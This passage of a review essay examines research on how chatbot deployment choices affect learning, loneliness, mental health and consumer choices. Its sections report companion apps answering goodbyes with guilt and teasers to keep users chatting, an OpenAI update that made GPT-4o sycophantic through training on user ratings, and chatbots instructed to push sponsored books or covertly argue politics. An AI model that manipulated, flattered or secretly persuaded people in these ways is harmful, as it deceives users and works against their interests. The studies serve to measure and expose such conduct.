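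What people asked the assistant for seems to have mattered more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and these participants solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who had not used it solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison is not randomised, but the groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand.

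### A plain chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that an ordinary chatbot helped students learn even without a tutoring prompt. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in Vermont, 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, and half could use no AI.

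On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, the ChatGPT group scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later, their advantage on the test was 0.21 SD, and the essays they wrote without AI were better by 0.24 SD. Each of these later results had about a 7–8% probability of arising by chance if ChatGPT made no difference. Some of the immediate gain may reflect cheating, because students with ChatGPT broke the test rules more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains about a fifth of that gain. They found no rule-breaking at the second session.

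The difference in tasks may explain why the result differs from the Turkish one. The Turkish exam tested students on the kind of problem they had just practised solving, so students who asked the chatbot for answers missed the practice they needed. The Middlebury test covered facts and concepts. Students there most often asked ChatGPT to explain something, and those with access spent a slightly larger share of their time reading and searching and a smaller share writing. The Middlebury students were also older and academically strong. Because the trials differed in all these ways, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

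The studies agree more closely on the effects of different ways of using the chatbot. Contractor and Reyes sorted the Middlebury students by their chat logs. Those who had ChatGPT write for them handed in first essays rated 1.5 SD above the control group's, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's. Students who used it for explanations kept most of their advantage on the tests. Only 9% of the AI users, perhaps six or seven students, had simply delegated the work, so this contrast depends on very few people.

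Programmers show a similar pattern. Contractor and Reyes describe an Anthropic study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code did better than those who delegated the work or kept sending it errors to fix. Liu and colleagues point out that the sample was small.

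Another reason to be careful with the Middlebury result is that both groups studied for about the same length of time, while students at home may use AI to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues, who found that among Chinese secondary students who used AI, the fall in exam scores was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

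### Steering students towards learning

Contractor and Reyes also collected six experiments that randomly varied how students used an AI tool. In four of them, guided use beat unguided use by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four is the Turkish trial, where the difference was 0.18 SD. In another, Hou and colleagues gave engineering students a structured sequence of prompts.

The exceptions are a Munich trial by Bassner and colleagues and a Nottingham trial by Franco and colleagues. The Munich trial compared ChatGPT with a tutor designed to guide students through a programming exercise. In the Nottingham trial, students learning Esperanto received written advice on using ChatGPT well. A Berlin experiment by Fischer and colleagues instead varied when students could use an AI tutor during a session on microeconomics. Some had it throughout, and others only after reading on their own for ten minutes.

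| Effect on a later test without AI, in SD, compared with no AI | Freer use | Guided or restricted use |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| Construction engineering (Hou) | +0.09 | +0.86 |
| Programming, Munich | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Microeconomics, Berlin | +0.34 | +0.13 |

Guidance does not reliably help. The differences in Munich and Nottingham are small, and by far the largest benefit came from the engineering trial, which had only 95 students. In Berlin, students may have lost something by waiting for the tutor. A deployer that makes help harder to get will stop some students from copying but keep useful explanations from others.

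A stronger model may not make much difference. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between trials that used different versions of ChatGPT, even though GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. This is weak evidence, because the trials also differ in subject, students and tests.

### Tutors that raised scores

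Several trials of tutoring products have found gains. The largest, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores on an independently designed test rose by 0.26 SD more than those of the other classes, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD.

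Students sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations, and Gemini gave direct solutions in 2% of its messages. The teaching changed along with the software. Teachers set the goals, wrote opening prompts, put students in pairs at a shared device and led a discussion afterwards. Google and Fab AI consider this work no less essential than Gemini. No class used ordinary Gemini in the same kind of lesson, so the trial cannot show how much the tutoring feature contributed.

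A Nigerian trial by De Simone and colleagues suggests that the lesson itself may matter a lot. Teachers guided after-school English sessions with Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, and students' English improved by 0.24 standard deviations.

In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students in England who revised for science exams with an AI tutor called Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than students who revised as usual. About 31% of those who took the first test missed the second, and more of them were from the control group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

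*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains, but it counted differences of up to 0.25 SD as equivalent, about as large as the whole effect in Sierra Leone. The AI tutors used two prompts, one for planning lessons and one for teaching them, whereas Bastani and colleagues had needed teachers to supply solutions and likely mistakes for every problem. If newer models can work those out themselves, a school can set up a tutor with much less labour.

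OpenAI has tested its tutoring feature, study mode, on more than 300 college students. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that students with study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than students who used search engines and videos without AI. There was no clear difference in neuroscience, possibly because technical problems cut into study time. No group used ordinary ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether study mode is better than the chatbot most students already use.

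None of these trials repeats the Turkish design at a larger scale with a current model, so the evidence that AI tutors can raise scores is stronger than the evidence that the tutoring form causes the gains.

### When an ordinary chatbot is also available

In the Turkish trial, students with GPT Tutor could not open any other website or application, and a teacher and another staff member watched to make sure. At home, a student who asks a tutor for the answer and gets a question back can ask an ordinary chatbot instead. The trial did not test whether GPT Tutor's protection would still work when students have that option.

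For a rough calculation from the study's results, suppose that students who leave the tutor for an ordinary chatbot suffer the average GPT Base effect, and the rest get the average GPT Tutor effect. If half of the students leave, exam scores end up about 9% below those of students with no AI. If 95% leave, scores end up 16% below, almost as low as if everyone had used GPT Base. The real loss could be greater, because the students most inclined to copy are probably the first to leave.

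Google and Fab AI say that voluntary take-up of new tools and programmes often stays around 5%, but that figure comes from fields as varied as health and farming and is weak evidence about study modes. In their own trial, where teachers built the tool into lessons, 69% of students completed the 12 hours requested. The Nottingham trial is closer to home use, since its students had ordinary ChatGPT and only written advice to use it for learning. The advice reduced how often students pasted in questions but did not raise their exam scores.

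Study mode also depends on students choosing it. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the team behind ChatGPT accepts that people can use the standard version as an "answer machine". OpenAI offers both, so a student with a deadline can use the standard version to finish the homework. Even in OpenAI's trial, some students used study mode much less than others during sessions of about 40 minutes.

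In Contractor and Reyes's mathematical model, a student values both knowledge and the quality of the finished essay, and hands the writing over to AI when the AI's essay is good enough compared with the student's own. The more the student values knowledge, the better the AI's essay has to be. So more students will be tempted to delegate as models improve, unless something also makes knowledge worth more to them. Exams without AI could do that, but only if they count for enough. In the Turkish trial, the exam and the practice problems both counted towards final grades, and students still copied.

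A company could also make tutoring the default. Study mode currently runs on system instructions, a deployment choice that OpenAI can change without retraining the model. In *Introducing study mode*, the company says it plans to train the behaviour into its main models once it has learned what works best. The models would then tend to tutor even in products whose makers had never written a tutoring prompt. But the same models also serve people who need an answer and don't want to learn how to find it. A model would have to distinguish a student avoiding homework from an accountant checking a figure, often when both had typed the same few words. The student could also switch to a rival's chatbot.

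## Chatbots built as companions, as therapy and as general assistants

Companies also sell much the same language models as friends, as therapists and as general assistants. A companion app such as Replika or Character.ai gives the model a name and a personality and encourages the user to keep coming back to talk. A therapy chatbot is meant to reduce the symptoms of an illness, and a general assistant such as ChatGPT takes on whatever the user brings. People also turn to general assistants for companionship and emotional support. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults, carried out before a trial in the UK, in which a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and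 only 5% an app built for companionship.

### Persona and memory

A warm persona makes a chatbot more pleasant and may make it easier to talk about something painful. It may also make people attached to a product that does little for them. Kirk and colleagues tested this by making Meta's Llama-3.1-70B warmer or colder with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it ran. At the warm end, the model joked, described its feelings and expressed interest in the user, and at the cold end it was formal and distant. The model's weights stayed the same, so this counts here as a change in deployment form, although steering intervenes more directly in the model than a system prompt does.

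The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five levels of chatbot warmth. Participants talked with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the warm versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more engaging.

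Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across all the groups, 23% of participants came to like the model less while growing sadder at parting from it. This pattern is a statistical profile, not a diagnosis of addiction, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one.

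The attachment brought no measurable benefit. After a month, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 SD (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05), and the groups did not detectably differ in loneliness or social connection. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 SD) than people assigned to discuss politics.

Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that warmth had risen by about one point out of ten each year. On the experiment's scale, where 0 is Llama's normal behaviour and 1 is the warmest version, the median 2025 model was at about 0.3 and attachment peaked at 0.5, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

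Memory lets a chatbot continue an earlier conversation without the user having to explain everything again. It also means a company stores a growing record of private matters. In the trial, giving the model access to past chats had little effect on attachment or health, though it made people see the model as slightly more of a friend. Even without memory, people rated the warm versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth alone gave some impression of being remembered. But a month of short chats is a weak test of memory, because a companion used for years has much more to remember.

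### Voice and time spent

A voice carries tone and suits people who find typing hard, but it also makes a chatbot sound more like a person. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI tested whether this affects users. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned them to personal conversations, non-personal ones or any topic they liked. Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use did not differ significantly between the assigned conditions.

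Earlier accounts of the trial put more emphasis on the voices. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's paper on it, reports that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users once the analysis controlled for time spent. That adjustment undoes some of the randomisation. If a voice leads people to talk for longer, someone who talks to it for ten minutes a day may be a light user for the voice group, while someone who types for ten minutes is a heavy user for the text group. Any difference between those two people may then reflect the kind of user each one is, as well as the effect of the voice.

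The clearest pattern in the trial is that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever condition they were in. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, the top tenth of users by time were almost three times as likely as the bottom tenth to feel distress if ChatGPT was unavailable. But the trial didn't assign people an amount of use, and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Participants as a whole ended the month less lonely and socialising less. Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether it caused either change.

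This matters for session limits, which protect people only if time spent with a chatbot is itself harmful. A trial from November 2026 provides better evidence that it might be. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time with them. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI.

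About 84% of the participants, who gave up AI for two weeks, had used it mostly for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would have given to ChatGPT. An assistant may therefore reduce human contact even without a persona or emotional talk, because it is easier to ask than a colleague. The participants knew they were abstaining, which may have affected their answers, and a two-week ban is much more drastic than a daily limit.

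### Whether companions relieve loneliness

Some randomised evidence favours companions. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to a caring chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, watching YouTube did little and a regular AI assistant helped only slightly, so the companion form seems to have mattered. People who used the companion daily for a week felt relief throughout, but Sasin's summary of the research, also titled *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, describes the effect as temporary without longer use.

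Trials that measured loneliness after several weeks are less favourable. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some texted daily with a chatbot designed as an ideal supportive friend, others texted daily with a random fellow student, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, even though the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion or play word games for 21 days, and found no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. The companion was not especially habit-forming either. In a follow-up survey after the study, 22% of respondents had kept using it, compared with 62% for the word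 games.

The largest trial found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, those asked to hold the conversations became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample size as 12,365 and reports that participants rated the conversations as pleasant. A trial of that size can detect very small changes, so the consistency of the results is more informative than their statistical significance.

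These findings are consistent if a chat briefly improves someone's mood but doesn't reduce loneliness over weeks, or takes up time they would have spent with other people. The students in the UBC trial felt less negative after talking to the chatbot than after journaling, but stayed just as lonely. Kirk and colleagues also found that mood improved slightly right after conversations with warm models, though this effect shrank over the month.

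The results could differ for people who have nobody else to talk to. First-year students are surrounded by possible friends, and the French trial asked people to have conversations that many would not have sought. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, thinks companions could still be valuable to more isolated people, such as older adults. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a randomised trial of 120 severely lonely students in which those who used Replika felt better. They followed a detailed plan of conversations and exercises, so the plan may explain some of the improvement. Osmonbekov also mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, although a decline in a pilot is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups.

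*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month observational study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did so tended to become lonelier. Following people over time helps establish whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, but a bereavement or a move to a new city could cause both.

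### Therapy and crisis handling

The first clinical trial of a generative AI therapist tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and several colleagues recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and published the results in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (*NEJM AI*, March 2025). About half got Therabot, and the rest went on a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression.

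Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. After eight weeks, scores on a depression questionnaire had fallen by 7.9 points in the Therabot group and 4.2 points in the waiting-list group, so the chatbot accounts for a little under half of the improvement. That is still a large effect by the standards of psychological treatment. But people on a waiting list know that they are not getting treatment yet, and no group used an ordinary chatbot or saw a human therapist. The trial shows that Therabot is probably better than no treatment, but it doesn't show whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT would work as well.

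Therabot also differs from a companion in more than form, because its makers trained the model on therapy conversations. Training went badly wrong with two earlier chatbots, according to The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025). The first expressed suicidal thoughts of its own, and the second kept blaming users' problems on their parents. All three had the same purpose, so the improvement came largely from changing the model. Companion apps usually lack such training and testing. Heinz and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), say that nobody trains or evaluates these apps to treat clinical symptoms.

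The trial had a safeguard that would be hard to copy in a mass product. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week.

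Most chatbots rely on software to recognise a crisis and direct the person to a helpline or a human. This can connect people with help they would not have looked for. If the software misses the signs, the chatbot may stay in character or agree with the user's despair, and if the software reacts too readily, people may stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Shorter sessions might therefore make crisis handling more dependable, even if time spent with a chatbot does no harm in itself.

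### How a chatbot replies to a goodbye

When a user says goodbye, the company has a last chance to keep them in the app. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye contained an emotional appeal, such as guilt at leaving so soon or a hint of something still to come. The share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, made no emotional appeals.

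The contrast with Flourish suggests that ownership and purpose matter, but it rests on a single app, and the six apps also use different models. Revenue can't be the whole explanation, since Chai and PolyBuzz both carried advertising. The audit can't show that any company planned the appeals, since a model trained on human conversation may produce "You're leaving already?" without being told to.

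To test the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies, chosen at random, and only this message differed between groups. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent |
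|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

People stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after some of the other messages, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who kept writing after one of the appeals, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, and many were polite about it. In a follow-up, the hint worked equally well after a five-minute conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

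An extra minute or so is a small harm, and most conversations contain no goodbye. Users said goodbye in only 11.5% of more than 20,000 conversations on Flourish, though they did so more often in longer ones. It is more worrying that users may not leave an app over the most effective tactic. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the replies to another 1,137 people, the pleading and the grabbed arm made them much more inclined to leave the app, but the hint did not.

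Saying goodbye to a cold chatbot can also hurt. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their chatbot after a month. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the other versions.

### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, even when they are wrong. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April.

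Developers train chat models partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. A simplified version is:

score = quality + weight × chance of a thumbs-up

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and each possible reply is scored by adding its quality to its chance of a thumbs-up multiplied by a weight. A candid reply has a quality of 0.8 and a 0.5 chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a quality of 0.6 and a 0.9 chance (all invented figures). The candid reply scores higher at a weight of 0.2 (0.90 to 0.78), but the flattering one scores higher at a weight of 1 (1.5 to 1.3). The order changes at a weight of 0.5, so several modest changes could shift a model from candour to flattery without anyone intending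 it.

OpenAI tentatively gave a similar explanation. It said several changes had each looked beneficial but together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Tests on small groups of users had gone well because users liked the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

The arithmetic resembles the weighted scores that X uses to rank posts, but X can change a weight, and so the feed, without changing its prediction models. When OpenAI trained on the ratings, the tendency to flatter became part of GPT-4o itself and would have carried over to any product that used the same model weights. This is a boundary case between form and model, because a button in the interface and the choice of approval as an objective together changed the model's tendencies. A new system prompt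 helped but was evidently not enough, since OpenAI later withdrew the update.

The warmth trial shows why ratings of single conversations can mislead. Warm models had an 11-point advantage in the first session, almost three times their advantage a month later. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training on such short-term preferences may explain why current models are already so sociable and sycophantic. Their experiment did not train a model on ratings, so it supports only one step of that argument, that first impressions exaggerate lasting appeal.

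### Lawsuits, age limits and laws

Families have sued several chatbot companies over suicides. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle cases including one brought by the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Others have sued OpenAI, including a Canadian mother (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued the company on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged suicide and given dangerous medical advice (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits*). OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘OpenAI is hurting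 kids’*).

No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. Even a detailed chat log can't show what a person would have done without the chatbot. The trials above can't show this either, because their participants were mostly healthy adults followed for a few weeks. An average effect close to zero is also compatible with severe harm to a very small number of people.

Companies have also restricted access by age. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and applies stricter settings to those it thinks are minors. It will sometimes apply these settings to adults and fail to apply them to teenagers.

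California's first companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. In October 2026 New York went further and banned certain chatbot behaviours with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Mills reports that California passed another child-safety law the same month. In its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states during the year and warns that the rules are becoming fragmented.

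McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape chatbot safety laws to exempt some of their main products. Judging by the British survey, a law covering only apps sold as companions would miss most of the people who use AI for company.

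## How revenue and competition select a form of deployment, and how long it lasts

In most of the trials described so far, researchers decided which prompt, ranking or persona people got. Outside trials, the decision is usually made by a company that needs the product to pay for itself, and determinists argue that competition leaves the company little choice. How much harm this does depends on how closely profit follows users' welfare, which depends on who pays.

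### Three ways to fund the same assistant

Suppose a provider has one language model and can build several products on it. Its income depends on its source of revenue:

advertising income = hours of use × advertising revenue per hour

subscription income = number of subscribers × fee

A public provider follows its mandate instead, which might be to raise exam results or to stay within a budget.

In the invented example below, 1,000 people try an assistant for a month. An advertising company would earn 50 cents for each hour they use it, and a subscription company would charge $10. The last column shows how much better off the average person is than if the assistant did not exist, before subtracting any payment.

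| Invented example | Hours of use | Advertising income | Subscribers | Subscription income | Benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief: answers and stops | 4,000 | $2,000 | 300 | $3,000 | $12 |
| Chatty: keeps suggesting more | 7,000 | **$3,500** | 250 | $2,500 | $8 |
| Clinging: makes people uneasy without it | 6,000 | $3,000 | 350 | **$3,500** | $5 |

The advertising company picks the chatty design, and the subscription company picks the clinging one. If the law or fear of a scandal rules out the clinging design, the subscription company picks the brief one, which is also the best for users. A public provider picks the brief design if its mandate rewards it for helping users, but the chatty one if its budget depends on hours of use.

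What someone will pay for a product depends on the difference between having it and being without it. A company can widen that difference by improving life with the product or by making life without it worse. The second method can explain why people pay most for the assistant that does them the least good. Kirk and colleagues' warm chatbots made being without them worse, since people grew sadder at parting from them but no healthier. A companion app that charges a monthly fee can profit from that sadness.

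Flat-fee subscriptions also give the company a reason to limit heavy use. It pays for the computing power behind every answer, so its most profitable customers, like a gym's, are those who renew but hardly use the service. The company gains if people are attached enough to keep subscribing, but it loses money on the heaviest users.

Advertising serves users well when the extra time they spend on a product is worthwhile to them, as it may be with music, and when they can easily leave for something better. Prosocial rankers slightly raised time spent on X, which suggests that a feed can sometimes improve without losing its audience. The company's interests and the user's diverge when the user wants to finish quickly. An advertising company can also increase its revenue per hour of use. A question about mortgages is worth more to advertisers than an hour of small talk, so the company may care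 less about keeping people talking than about influencing what they buy.

### Mixing advertisements and subscriptions

Many companies combine the two. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a monopoly that sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each of its plans. People differ in how much they value quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the company cannot see how much any one person values it.

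A company that lives on subscriptions alone has a reason to give some people nothing. If it offers a good cheap plan, customers who would have bought the expensive one switch down. The company therefore subtracts those lost fees from what a low-value customer is worth to it:

virtual value = person's value − (share of people with higher values / density of people at that value)

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, someone with a value of 0.4 has a virtual value of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Everyone with a value below 0.5 has a negative virtual value, so the company would leave half the population without a useful service, although they would all have benefited from one.

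Advertising income can make those people worth serving. In the model, some of the people who see the most advertisements gain, but subscribers lose, including those who see none. Advertisements make the middle plans worse, so premium customers have a poorer alternative and the company charges them more for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues also find that a moderate cap on advertising can be better for consumers overall than either no limit or a ban, because a ban removes the money that pays for the free service.

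The model includes only one company and assumes that better answers make advertisements more valuable, an effect nobody has measured directly. It also assumes that users always want higher quality. The company cannot choose a chatty or clingy design, so the model probably makes both advertising and subscriptions look better than they are.

### A platform that many users would rather nobody used

Social media provides evidence that people pay to avoid being left out. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments run in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks, under rules that made it in their interest to answer honestly. They then asked the same question on the assumption that the other participating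 students at the university had also been offered money to leave. Finally, they asked students what price they would put on deactivating all participating students' accounts at once, including their own.

| Average payment a user requires for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| To leave when the other participants are also asked to | $39 | $37 |
| For all participants to leave together | −$24 | −$6 |

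The negative figures mean that the average user would pay to have everyone leave. Among active users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram were willing to pay something for this.

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the reversal with a formula:

value of using the platform when others do = value of the platform's existence − value of being a non-user among users

For TikTok, 55 = −24 − (−79), so staying off TikTok while everyone else is on it feels, on average, about $79 worse over four weeks than a world without TikTok. For Instagram, the figure is $53. These numbers are rough because the collective plan covered only the students who took part, and some of their friends would have stayed online. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed, fear of missing out was the most common reason.

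The same questions about map apps gave a large positive value for their existence, so a general dislike of technology companies does not explain the result. The sample is a bigger worry, because only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in a deactivation study, and people willing to do that may like the platforms less than average. Participants also thought the collective Instagram deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, though those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

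Switching from advertising to subscriptions would not free these students to leave. Someone who would have to be paid $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks would presumably pay a fee to stay. Competition would not help much either, because a better platform starts without their friends. A company can even gain by making non-users feel more excluded. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows texts from Android phones in green bubbles.

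General assistants such as ChatGPT are probably more like map apps, because people mostly use them alone and don't miss social events by not having one. A student or job applicant whose rivals all use one may still feel obliged to use one too.

### Advertisements inside chatbot answers

Advertising in an assistant can appear beside the answer or in the answer itself. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested both in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the titles as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

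| Form | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people chose at random, 20% would pick a sponsored book. Replacing a search page with a chatbot made no statistically significant difference to the share who picked one, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly, so the instruction mattered much more here than the choice of model. No model blocked the instruction's effect, whereas GPT-5.2 did in Costello and colleagues' conspiracy experiment.

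The chatbots praised nearly all sponsored books, but people were most likely to choose one when the chatbot added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. The chatbots did not rely mainly on lies. The label probably had so little effect because it identified the sponsored books but did not correct the unfair descriptions of the others.

Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and hidden versions about two weeks after the rest, so random assignment does not fully protect comparisons between the two batches. The harm to readers is also uncertain. They were about as likely as the other groups to keep their book when offered a dollar instead, and learning about the promotion lowered that share by only about five percentage points. The researchers picked sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, but a real sponsor's product might be worse or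 more expensive.

Models will also recommend more expensive products. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, when gently nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. It also reports that a short request for a comparison table largely prevented this steering in twelve models, but that defence only protects people who think to ask for a table.

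### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

A company could also use an assistant to secretly shift opinions. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a working assistant for *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* and had 3,160 American voters use it for a month. They then randomly assigned some voters to a version that argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters kept the ordinary version, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

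Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These correspond to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points in votes on a basic income of $1,500 a month, though the 1-point shift is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

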